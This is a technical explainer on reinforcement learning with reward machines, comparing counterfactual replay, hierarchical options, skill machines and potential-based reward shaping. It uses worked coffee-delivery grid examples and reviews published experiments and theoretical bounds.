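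CRM doesn't help when steps taken in one stage of a task are no use for learning another. Suppose a building has three floors with one task on each, and a lift takes the agent up after each task and never brings it back down. On the first floor, the machine is always in its first state. Replaying those steps from the second state fills in entries for being on the first floor with its task already finished, which never happens. The entries the agent uses get the same updates as under the baseline, but CRM does three times the computation. With a neural network, the useless examples might also slow learning, because they take up space in the training batches.

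The coffee task is the opposite case, because the agent uses the same corridors before and after it gets the coffee. Most tasks probably fall in between.

### Comparison with hindsight experience replay

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, also reuses past steps by relabelling them. It trains one policy for many goals, such as "reach this cell", and gives the policy the current goal as an input. When a run misses its goal, the software stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, so the failed run also provides an example of success. As *GCHR* (2025) describes, the new goal can be the run's final state or any other state the agent reached later in the run.

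The justification is much the same as for CRM. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent's goal does not affect how the environment responds, so an off-policy method can replay a run with any goal.

Hindsight experience replay changes the goal, whereas CRM keeps the goal and changes how much of it the agent is assumed to have achieved. If the agent walks straight to the office without coffee, hindsight experience replay would relabel the run as a success at reaching (4,4). The agent would learn the way to that cell, but not that going there is worth more after fetching coffee. CRM teaches the agent this by also scoring the run as if the agent had already fetched coffee.

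According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), hindsight experience replay assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The goal "get coffee, then go to the office" does not fit the second assumption if the state is only the agent's position.

Hindsight experience replay has an advantage over CRM when rewarding events are rare. It can treat wherever a run ended as the goal, so every run gives it a success to learn from. With CRM, if the agent wanders for a whole run without reaching the office, every example has a reward of 0, and a value table that started at 0 stays at 0.

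### How much training is enough

The convergence theorem for CRM does not show how many steps training takes. Several newer papers prove rates for learning with reward machines, but none of the results below applies to CRM with ordinary Q-learning. Most are for model-based methods, which estimate the environment's transition probabilities and then plan with them. Like CRM, these methods rely on the fact that the environment responds in the same way in every machine state, so the agent only has to learn the environment's behaviour once.

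QR-Max, introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025), reduces the experience an agent needs by learning the environment and the reward machine separately. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each environment state, and treats the result as known after m tries. Until then, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible return, which encourages it to explore. The machine's transitions are deterministic, so the agent needs to observe each one only once.

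The total number of observations needed is at most

|S| × |A| × m + |S| × |U|

where |S|, |A| and |U| are the numbers of environment states, actions and machine states. A method that learned every product state separately would need |S| × |U| × |A| × m. The researchers used m = 39 in their experiments. With the office grid's 108 cells and four actions, the totals would be:

| Machine states | Learning the environment once | Learning every product state |
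|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17,280 | 67,392 |
| 1,024 | 127,440 | 17,252,352 |

Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of optimal by more than a chosen margin has a polynomial bound that depends on the first of these totals, not the second. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an agent that can observe the machine state, but the agent doesn't need to have the machine's rules. A variant that has the rules adds counterfactual updates, and in three experiments it matched the optimal policy in 13% to 29% as many steps as QR-Max. Another extension groups continuous states into buckets, but its guarantee holds only if the states within each bucket are similar enough.

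Other results bound the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study runs of a fixed length H with a known machine. The machine's transitions may be random, as when an item is sometimes not ready for collection. After T steps in total, the regret of their method grows roughly as

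√(H × |S| × |A| × T)

which is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The number of machine states appears only inside a logarithm. A method that ignores the machine's structure has a worst-case regret at least √|U| times as large, which is a factor of 2 for four machine states and 32 for 1,024.

This rate applies only once T is at least H³ × |S|³ × |A|², which is about 20 trillion steps for the office grid with runs of 100 steps. With fewer steps, a different term dominates the bound, so the theorem is of little use for training runs of a practical length. Lin and Zhang also prove that an agent can first explore without any reward and then plan for any non-Markovian reward, given a good enough planner. The bound on the number of exploratory runs is polynomial, but it grows with the fifth power of the number of environment states.

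Patrols and other endless tasks have no fixed run length, so the natural measure is the average reward per step. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves regret bounds for this case. The agent observes the machine state but must learn the machine's rules. For the office grid with a four-state machine, the main factor in the bound is about a quarter of the one for a comparable method that ignores the machine's structure. Both bounds also grow with the time needed to get between the product states that are hardest to connect. If the machine is deterministic, a smaller quantity can replace that time, and in some tasks the reduction is proportional to the number of machine states.

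The result closest to ordinary Q-learning is in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that choose among options, or sub-policies for parts of the task. The expected squared error of the Q-values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many rounds. The guarantee assumes that, however the agent chooses among the options, it eventually settles into one group of recurring states that doesn't depend on where it started. The resulting policy is the best way to choose among the given options, but it may not be the best policy overall if the options are poor.

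The proof also requires every round to update every entry in the table, which needs a simulator that can start from any state. CRM updates the entries for all machine states, but only for the environment state the agent is in. Saha and colleagues leave open the use of neural networks and the case where each round updates only some entries.

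## Splitting the task and shaping the reward

A reward machine already divides its task into parts, so an agent can learn one option for each of the machine's edges, plus an upper policy that chooses which edge to try next. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). HRM often quickly finds a way to finish the task, but not always the best way. Another method, reward shaping, keeps the task whole and adds rewards along the way in a form that cannot change which policy is best.

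### One option per edge

The option for the edge from u to v can start in any environment state, as long as the machine is in u. It stops when the machine leaves u by any edge or when the run ends. The machine stays in u while the option runs, so the option's policy needs only the environment state as input.

The coffee-and-mail machine has nine edges, which gives nine options:

| Machine state | Options |
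|---|---|
| u0 (nothing collected) | get the coffee; get the mail; stay in u0 |
| u1 (has coffee) | get the mail; stay in u1 |
| u2 (has mail) | get the coffee; stay in u2 |
| u3 (has both) | go to the office; stay in u3 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues train each option on the machine's own reward, with a bonus r⁺ when the machine crosses the option's edge and a penalty r⁻ when it leaves by another edge. The options for staying get neither. In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0, so an agent that accidentally picked up the mail on its way to the coffee only missed the bonus. The published formula differs slightly from this description by also applying r⁻ to every step on which the machine stays in u. This makes no difference when r⁻ is 0, but a negative r⁻ would penalize each of those steps.

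As in CRM, the software replays each real step from every machine state, so all the options learn at once. Suppose the agent has nothing yet and steps onto the mail's cell. Leaving out the options for staying, the step gives these examples:

| Option | What the machine would do | Option's reward | Does the option stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0: get the coffee | move to u2 | 0 | yes |
| u0: get the mail | move to u2 | 1 | yes |
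| u1: get the mail | move to u3 | 1 | yes |
| u2: get the coffee | stay in u2 | 0 | no |
| u3: go to the office | stay in u3 | 0 | no |

The upper policy has its own table of Q-values, one for each environment state, machine state and option. It learns only when an option stops. If the option ran for k steps, the target is

R + γᵏ × (value of the best option in the next product state)

where R is the discounted reward that the machine gave during those steps. The bonuses and penalties do not count here. Suppose that, from the agent's current cell, the whole trip takes 12 steps if it gets the coffee first and 9 if it gets the mail first. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the upper policy should learn to choose the mail. From another cell it might choose the coffee.

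Designers can remove options that no good policy would use. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for staying in the same state and those that led to failures, such as breaking a decoration. This leaves five options for the coffee-and-mail machine.

HRM can learn quickly because each option gets a bonus after one leg of the trip. An agent that has never completed a delivery can still learn to reach the coffee machine.

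### The nearest coffee machine

The bonus teaches an option to cross its edge as soon as possible, whatever comes next. Suppose a building has two coffee machines:

| Coffee machine | Steps to the coffee | Steps from there to the office | Value to the coffee option | Value of the whole delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 |

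The coffee option learns to go to the near machine because it gets its bonus two steps sooner there, even though the best policy for the whole delivery goes to the far one. More training does not help, since the option is already optimal for its own reward. The upper policy cannot correct the mistake either, because it can only choose "get the coffee", not which machine to get it from.

This particular failure can occur only when the agent can choose where to cross an edge. If there is one coffee machine and one office, and the environment state is only the agent's position, every delivery passes through the same two cells, so taking the shortest route on each leg gives the shortest trip overall.

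A designer who expects the problem can give the two coffee machines separate events, each leading to its own state in the reward machine. HRM then learns an option for each coffee machine, and the upper policy can compare the full trips. But this makes the reward machine larger, and the designer has to know in advance which differences matter.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes both choosing between several options, as in HRM, and an alternative with a single option for each machine state. That single option ends when the agent satisfies the condition on any outgoing edge. If its Q-values also include the value of the next machine state, as in QRM, the agent can learn that reaching the far coffee machine is worth more.

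### Skills that combine

HRM's options can also be hard to reuse. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has learned to get blue objects and to get boxes. It can get a blue object and then a box, but it has no option for "a blue object that is not a box". Learning a separate option for every condition is impractical, because just three events allow 2⁸ = 256 conditions.

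Their agent instead learns one basic skill for each event, before it has any task. The skill is a table or network of Q-values with an extra input, the goal, which is the set of events that will hold when the agent decides to stop. Stopping where the skill's event holds gives a reward of 1. The software can then combine skills without further training:

- For "A or B", it takes the larger of the two Q-values.
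- For "A and B", it takes the smaller.
- For "not A", it adds the values for a task where every goal succeeds and one where none does, and subtracts the value for A.

The extra input makes "and" work. Suppose a blue ball and a red box are on the agent's left, and a blue box is farther away on its right. With ordinary Q-values, going left has a high value for both "blue" and "box", so the smaller of the two values is also high and the agent might go left. With the extra input, the software compares the skills one goal at a time. Stopping at the blue ball has a low value for "box", and stopping at the red box has a low value for "blue". Only the blue box has a high value for both, so the agent goes right.

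Some tasks also forbid an event along the way, so the agent records whether events such as "decoration" have changed since it began using its current skill. The software can then build a skill for "get coffee without touching a decoration".

Given a new reward machine, the software first plans over the machine alone. In each machine state, it finds the edge with the highest value, then combines basic skills to cross that edge while avoiding edges with a value of 0. For the coffee task, this gives "coffee without a decoration" in u0 and "office without a decoration" in u1. The machine states and these combined skills form the skill machine.

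In the office building, the researchers trained 11 basic skills once, for 100,000 steps, and used them in four experiments. The combined skills were close to optimal without any training on the tasks. In the longest task, the agent had to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, then patrol. Only HRM and the agents with skill machines learned it; Q-learning and CRM did not within 400,000 steps.

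Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method in a game where the agent sees images and collects coloured shapes. The combined skills were again close to optimal on average, but on the hardest tasks, small errors in the basic skills sometimes accumulated and made the agent fail.

The researchers prove that the planned skill machine always completes its task if the basic skills are exact, the environment is deterministic, and the agent can satisfy every edge's condition from any environment state. A door that locks behind the agent could violate the last condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover speed. The planner picks each skill without knowing how far apart things are, so the agent still goes to the nearest coffee machine.

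They also prove that some combination of basic skills always gives the best policy, but planning over the machine may not find it. To improve the result, they train the agent further with Q-learning. During this training, the agent chooses actions by the larger of γ times its own estimate and (1 − γ) times the combined skill's value. With γ = 0.9, the skill has a weight of only 0.1, so it guides the agent mainly while the agent's own estimates are still low.

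More recent work on related problems examines how skills combine. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that earlier methods for reusing skills typically depend on fixed goals and do not explicitly combine skills in a hierarchy. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) predicts where and when each policy will reach its goal, and how likely it is to do so without breaking a constraint. A planner can chain these predictions. Given a policy for each coffee machine, it could find that going to the far one makes the whole trip shorter.

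### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent. These rewards change the task if they are chosen carelessly, as with the 0.2 bonus that made an agent step on and off the coffee machine's cell. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a real case from 1998 in which researchers were training a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

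The slides present a solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, in a paper of the same title. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the agent trains on the reward

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. The states here are product states, so the potential can depend on the machine state.

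Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows what this does to a run of N steps from s₀ to s_N:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in between cancel because the agent gains γⁱΦ(sᵢ) on arriving in state sᵢ and loses the same amount on leaving it. The last potential drops out if it is 0 at the end of every run. In a run that never ends, its discounted value tends to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking.

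Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without other knowledge of the environment, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

### Potentials from the coffee machine

Camacho and colleagues showed how to calculate potentials from the reward machine alone. Their method treats the machine as a tiny environment in which the agent can make any set of events σ happen in a single step. It then uses value iteration, a standard planning method, which starts with every value at 0 and repeats this update until nothing changes:

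v(u) = the largest value of δr(u, σ) + γv(δu(u, σ)) over all σ

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the best event in u1 is reaching the office, so v(u1) = 1. The best event in u0 is getting coffee, so v(u0) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both terminal states have value 0. This calculation works only for simple reward machines, because the rewards of a general machine also depend on the environment state.

The researchers then reverse the sign and set Φ = −v, which gives potentials of −0.9 in u0 and −1 in u1. The table shows the resulting rewards beside those for Φ = v. "Wait" means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged.

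| Step | Original reward | Reward with Φ = −v | Reward with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Fetch coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wait with coffee | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first line, for example, comes from 0 + 0.9 × (−0.9) − (−0.9) = 0.09.

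The rewards for Φ = −v look wrong. The agent earns more by wandering around than by fetching coffee, and more still by breaking a decoration. But the discounted totals show that none of this changes the task:

| Run | Original return | Return with Φ = −v | Return with Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee on step 1, deliver on step 4 | 0.729 | 1.629 | −0.171 |
| Break a decoration on step 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
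| Wander forever without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fetch coffee on step 1, then wander forever | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fetch coffee on step 1, break a decoration on step 2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

In the successful run, the rewards with Φ = −v are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, which give a discounted total of 0.09 + 0.081 + 1.458 = 1.629. Wandering forever without coffee gives 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration at once. Φ = −v adds 0.9 to the return of every policy from the start, and Φ = v subtracts 0.9, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

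The explanations in the two papers are therefore a little misleading. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that the higher reward for waiting with coffee, 0.10 instead of 0.09, encourages the agent to collect it. But the agent gives up 0.09 on the step that fetches the coffee, and the higher rewards afterwards only make up for that. Camacho and colleagues correctly note that an agent that breaks a decoration earns nothing more, whereas one that avoids decorations can keep collecting rewards. But if the second agent never delivers, those rewards only bring its return up to that of the first. They also say that the larger reward for delivery keeps fast completion optimal, but fast completion is still optimal with the opposite sign, when delivery gives a reward of 0.

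### Why the sign can still affect learning speed

The sign can change how soon the agent finds the best policy, but not which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. The proof compares two agents that learn from the same steps. One trains on shaped rewards and starts with Q-values q₀(s, a). The other trains on the original rewards and starts with q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Every update changes both tables by the same amount, so their entries always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so the agents choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual exploration rules.

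For the coffee task, adding the potentials to the starting values gives:

| Initial Q-values | Potential | Equivalent start without coffee | Equivalent start with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −v | −0.9 | −1 |
| 0 | v | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −v | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | v | 2.9 | 3 |

Without shaping, no Q-value in this task can be below 0, or above 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it. An agent that starts its Q-values at 0 with Φ = −v is therefore too pessimistic about everything it hasn't tried. Wandering turns out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat moves it has already tried. Fetching coffee turns out only as good as expected, so after one try of each, fetching coffee looks worst and breaking a decoration looks best. With Φ = v, the agent starts out optimistic. Ordinary steps turn out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried actions, and fetching coffee looks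 better than wandering or breaking a decoration.

Wiewiora notes that an agent with pessimistic starting values may need exponentially many steps to reach a goal for the first time. In a deterministic environment, optimistic starting values keep that number polynomial. So the opposite sign should work better when Q-values start at 0.

However, Toro Icarte and colleagues started their Q-values at 2 in the grid experiments, so the starting values are optimistic with either positive or negative potentials. Their negative potentials lower these values to 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it, close to the real upper limits, so the agent has less to unlearn. Positive potentials would raise them to 2.9 and 3. But positive potentials make having coffee look better than not having it, while negative ones make it look slightly worse. This account of the signs is derived from Wiewiora's theorem, and it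 would take an experiment to show which effect matters more.

The original work on shaping also supports using potentials that rise as the agent makes progress. Klassen's slides show that if Φ equals the true value of each state, the best policy has a shaped value of 0 in every state, which would make learning easy. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. By contrast, the negated potentials for the coffee task fall from −0.9 to −1 as the agent makes progress.

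Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's Q-values start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true state values as potentials on a 25 by 25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

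Starting values are harder to control in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko therefore suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which has the same effect as raising all the starting values by that constant. However, terminal states must keep a potential of 0, so the shift can make every ending look too attractive or too unattractive early in training.

### Why every ending needs the same potential

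Shaping changes the task if different endings have different potentials, because the last potential in a run does not cancel. Giving "broken" a lower potential than "done" would therefore change the task, even though it would remove the bonus for breaking a decoration.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, and chooses the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

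The same can happen in the coffee task. Suppose an agent taking a short route across a slippery floor has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee on step 4, and otherwise breaks a decoration on that step. A safe detour always delivers the coffee on step 6. Without shaping, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66 and the detour 0.59. If "broken" has a potential of −2 and "done" has 0, shaping lowers the short route's value by 0.1 × 0.9⁴ × 2 ≈ 0.13, which makes the detour the better choice. The designer may well prefer the detour, but then the penalty belongs in the reward machine, where everyone can see it.

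Toro Icarte and colleagues say that all terminal states must share the same potential. With discounting, that potential must also be 0 if shaping stops when the run ends. A shared potential of −2 would reduce the return of a delivery on step N by 2 × 0.9ᴺ, which is more than the delivery is worth, so never finishing would be better than delivering the coffee. Grześ shows that any shared constant is harmless without discounting.

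Time limits need the same care. Suppose the software stops a run after 10 steps and treats that as the end. With Φ = −v, an agent that wanders without coffee collects only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.59, so breaking a decoration on the first step, which earns 0.9, looks better. Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the run's last state to 0, even if that state has a different potential when it occurs in the middle of other runs. The wandering agent's last step then earns 0.9 instead of 0.09, which brings its total back to 0.9. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when software learns the potential function from data, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly, because training may not produce it.

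The condition also limits what shaping can do. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal gives a reward, every finite run that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close it came. Its method therefore leaves terminal potentials non-zero. This removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but has a stronger effect on learning speed.

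## Which training method works when

If the agent can observe the environment state, CRM is usually the best method to try first. HRM often improves faster at the start but settles on a worse policy, and reward shaping has helped in grids but not in environments with continuous states. This pattern comes from experiments that Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2022, which compared the three methods with a baseline of ordinary training on product states.

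### The 2022 comparison

| Environment | Tasks | Underlying training method | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | three deliveries and a patrol, all without breaking a decoration | Q-learning with a table | 60 |
| Crafting grid | making or fetching ten things, such as a bridge or an axe | Q-learning with a table | 6 on each of 10 maps |
| Box of moving coloured balls | touching balls in ten different orders | double DQN | 2 on each of 10 maps |
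| Simulated running robot | two tasks along a straight track | DDPG | 20 per task |

Double DQN is a version of DQN less prone to overestimating Q-values. In the first three environments, the researchers trained some agents on a single task and others on all the tasks.

CRM beat the baseline in every experiment and ended with the best policy in all but one. Its lead over the baseline was larger when agents trained on several tasks, because CRM learns about every task from every step. The lead was also much larger in the crafting grid than in the office, because rewards are rarer in the crafting grid. The researchers call Q-learning alone hopeless there.

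Shaping improved CRM and the baseline in both grids but made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. Shaping did help HRM slightly for some choices of option bonus and starting Q-values. With the moving balls, shaping made every method worse when agents trained on all ten tasks.

The sign of the potentials may be part of the reason. Negated potentials make an agent pessimistic if its Q-values start near 0, as they usually do in a neural network, but not if the Q-values start at 2, as they did in the grids. Reversing the sign would be an easy way to test this explanation.

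### Laps and straight runs

In the first robot task, the agent had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B as many times as possible. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step for using force. By the end of training, CRM averaged about 9 laps and HRM about 6. The baseline still performed no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to compute.

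CRM did well because a step that is useless at one stage of the lap, such as reaching A by chance when the next goal is B, can be useful at another. HRM lost time at the turns because its option for reaching B ends at B. The option therefore learns to arrive at full speed, and the robot runs a few steps too far before it can turn round, whereas CRM learned to slow down first.

In the second task, the robot had to run in one direction to point F, passing B, C, D and E on the way. The reward machine was a chain of six states and gave its reward of 1,000 only at F. HRM performed best, reaching F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

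Replaying steps from other machine states adds little here because the only step with a large reward is the one that reaches F, and a robot at F has already passed all the other points. HRM's options get a bonus at every point. Reaching each point at full speed also helps on the next stretch, so the best policy for each option is close to the best policy for the whole run. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed this task to favour HRM, so the result is evidence that CRM can do worse than HRM, but it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

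### How much a slower policy loses

How far behind HRM appears depends on the metric. Suppose the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and HRM's policy takes 104, with a reward of 1 at the end. The 2018 experiments scored agents by their discounted return as a fraction of the best policy's. HRM would then score γ⁴, which is 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.8. The 2022 experiments used the average reward per step, and HRM's would be 100/104 ≈ 0.96 of the best policy's, whatever the discount factor.

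At γ = 0.9, four wasted steps also lower the discounted score by 34%, whether the best route takes 10 steps or 100. With the average reward per step, the score is 10/14 ≈ 0.71 for the short task and 100/104 ≈ 0.96 for the long one.

However, the agents still train on discounted return, which can rank policies differently from reward per step when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always takes 10 steps to finish the task, while another takes 2 steps half the time and 20 the other half. At γ = 0.9, the second has the higher discounted return, 0.52 against 0.39. But it takes 11 steps on average, so the first gets more reward per step.

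In the office grid, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as an optimal policy, which the researchers computed in advance. With the moving balls, a score of 1 means it matched the best run by any method, so those scores don't show how close CRM came to the optimum.

### What the methods cost

These are the average running times without shaping, which made little difference:

| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
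|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Crafting grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Moving balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
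| Robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Robot, straight run | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

In the grids, CRM's running time grows with the number of machine states. The ten crafting tasks, as the researchers describe them, need about 42 non-terminal states in total. CRM therefore makes about 42 updates per step to the baseline's one, and it took 38 times as long. The four office tasks need 12 states, and CRM took 11 times as long as the baseline. HRM takes longer than CRM because it makes an update for every edge.

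The researchers trained the neural networks on a graphics processor, which does much of CRM's extra work in parallel. With one ball task, CRM took only about 10% longer than the baseline. With ten tasks, the larger training batches outweighed the benefit of parallel processing.

CRM also needs a large network. To match the older method, QRM, on the moving balls, CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units. QRM uses a separate network for each machine state, and each of these had six layers of 64 units. Counting the connections between these layers, a machine would need about 100 states for QRM's combined networks to be as large as CRM's.

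The comparison measures learning against steps in the environment, which favours CRM and HRM if steps take little time. In the time CRM took on the ten crafting tasks, the baseline could have run about 38 times as many steps. The extra steps might have closed some of the gap, but the researchers report a much longer baseline run only for the robot's lap task, where it made no difference.

### When the agent needs its own memory

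All these agents received the machine state as an input. An agent whose neural network carries information from step to step might be able to infer the state from past events. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether an agent learns to do this from reward alone.

The agent sees a string of symbols, about half of which it chooses and the rest of which are random. Each symbol updates the state of a hidden state machine, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one family of tasks, the symbols are binary digits and the finished number must be divisible by k. For the values of k in the table, the machine needs k states, one for each possible remainder.

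| Number of machine states (k) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from reward alone | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Change when the network also learns to predict the machine state | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.25 | +0.43 |

The highest possible success rate is 1. Agents needed no help when there were two or three states, but learning to predict the state made a large difference when there were five or more.

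The way events change the machine's state matters as well as the number of states. The machine that checks whether an agent has rung a bell an even number of times has only two states, but each ring swaps them, so an agent that loses count stays wrong. This machine is a permutation automaton, meaning that no event sends two different states to the same one. Allchin generated 103 random permutation automata and 50 other machines. The trained agents failed to represent the machine state in 86 of the 103 and in 20 of the 50, even though the same type of network could represent it when trained directly on the correct states.

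The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because a coffee event leads to u1 from both u0 and u1. The machines for many errands share this property, as did those that Allchin extracted from seven real process logs, including logs of loan applications and traffic fines. Agents could learn all seven. Giving an agent the machine state is therefore likely to matter most when the task involves counting.

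Allchin also shaped the reward, using the best achievable chance of success from each machine state as the potential. On the even-number task and the task with k = 3, networks trained this way represented the machine state about as well as networks trained to predict it. These potentials take account of how the environment behaves, whereas the 2022 potentials came from the machine alone.

Even a correct machine state may not contain everything an agent needs to remember. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a grid with a visible goal and an invisible path to it. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same for the rest of the run, so the agent has to remember which steps were safe. The only reward is 1 at the goal. A reward machine with one ordinary state can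 give this reward, but its state contains no information about the path.

Researchers call a machine perfect if the current observation and machine state predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. The one-state machine is not perfect, so an agent using it would still need its own memory.

Malegaonkar and colleagues used reward machines to classify tasks but did not give their agents the machine state. They tested five types of network with memory, one type without, and two exploration bonuses. The table shows success rates on the invisible path with one of the bonuses, averaged over ten runs. "Progress reward" means an extra 0.1 for each step forward along the path.

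| Network | Goal reward only | With bonus | With progress reward | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The bonus helped little unless the network could store what the agent had found. The progress reward helped all five memory networks more than the bonus did, and adding the bonus to it made four of them clearly worse.

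Frequent rewards did not help if they were unrelated to the path. When agents got a tiny reward for re-entering squares they already knew, the memory networks succeeded in only 2% to 7% of runs without a bonus. A small penalty for stepping off the path reduced success to zero for every network, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe and never reached the goal. Either bonus got the agents exploring again.

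The effect of a bonus also depended on the task. In a second environment, the agent had to look at an object near the start and pick the matching one later. Three of the memory networks did no better than chance (50%) without a bonus, but succeeded 91% to 98% of the time with the bonus from the table. In a third environment, the agent had to memorise a sequence that appeared on a fixed schedule, so there was nothing to explore and neither bonus made much difference.

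A designer who adds intermediate rewards to a reward machine should put them on edges that mark real progress. A penalty for exploring can keep the agent from ever crossing the first edge.

### Machines the agent has not seen before

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to train a policy that could follow an unfamiliar reward machine. If the policy is given its machine state only as a number, such as "state 3", that number means nothing in a new machine. The skill machines in the previous section avoid this problem by planning with basic skills. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single policy that takes the whole machine as input.

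The policy includes a graph neural network, which computes a list of numbers for each reward machine state from the edges and events around it. The policy combines the current state's numbers with what the agent sees and a memory of earlier steps. Two states in different machines can get similar numbers if the tasks remaining from each are similar.

Finding suitable training tasks was harder. Each task pairs a reward machine, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", with a building of up to six rooms. When the software chose the two independently at random, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. The building might have no red square, for example.

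A method called ATLAS keeps a store of pairs on which the agent's expected return is well below the best it has achieved so far. This favours problems that are solvable but not yet easy. One version also edits the stored pairs, such as by moving an object or adding a machine state. If a run ends partway through a machine, the software can also turn the state the agent reached into the goal of an easier problem.

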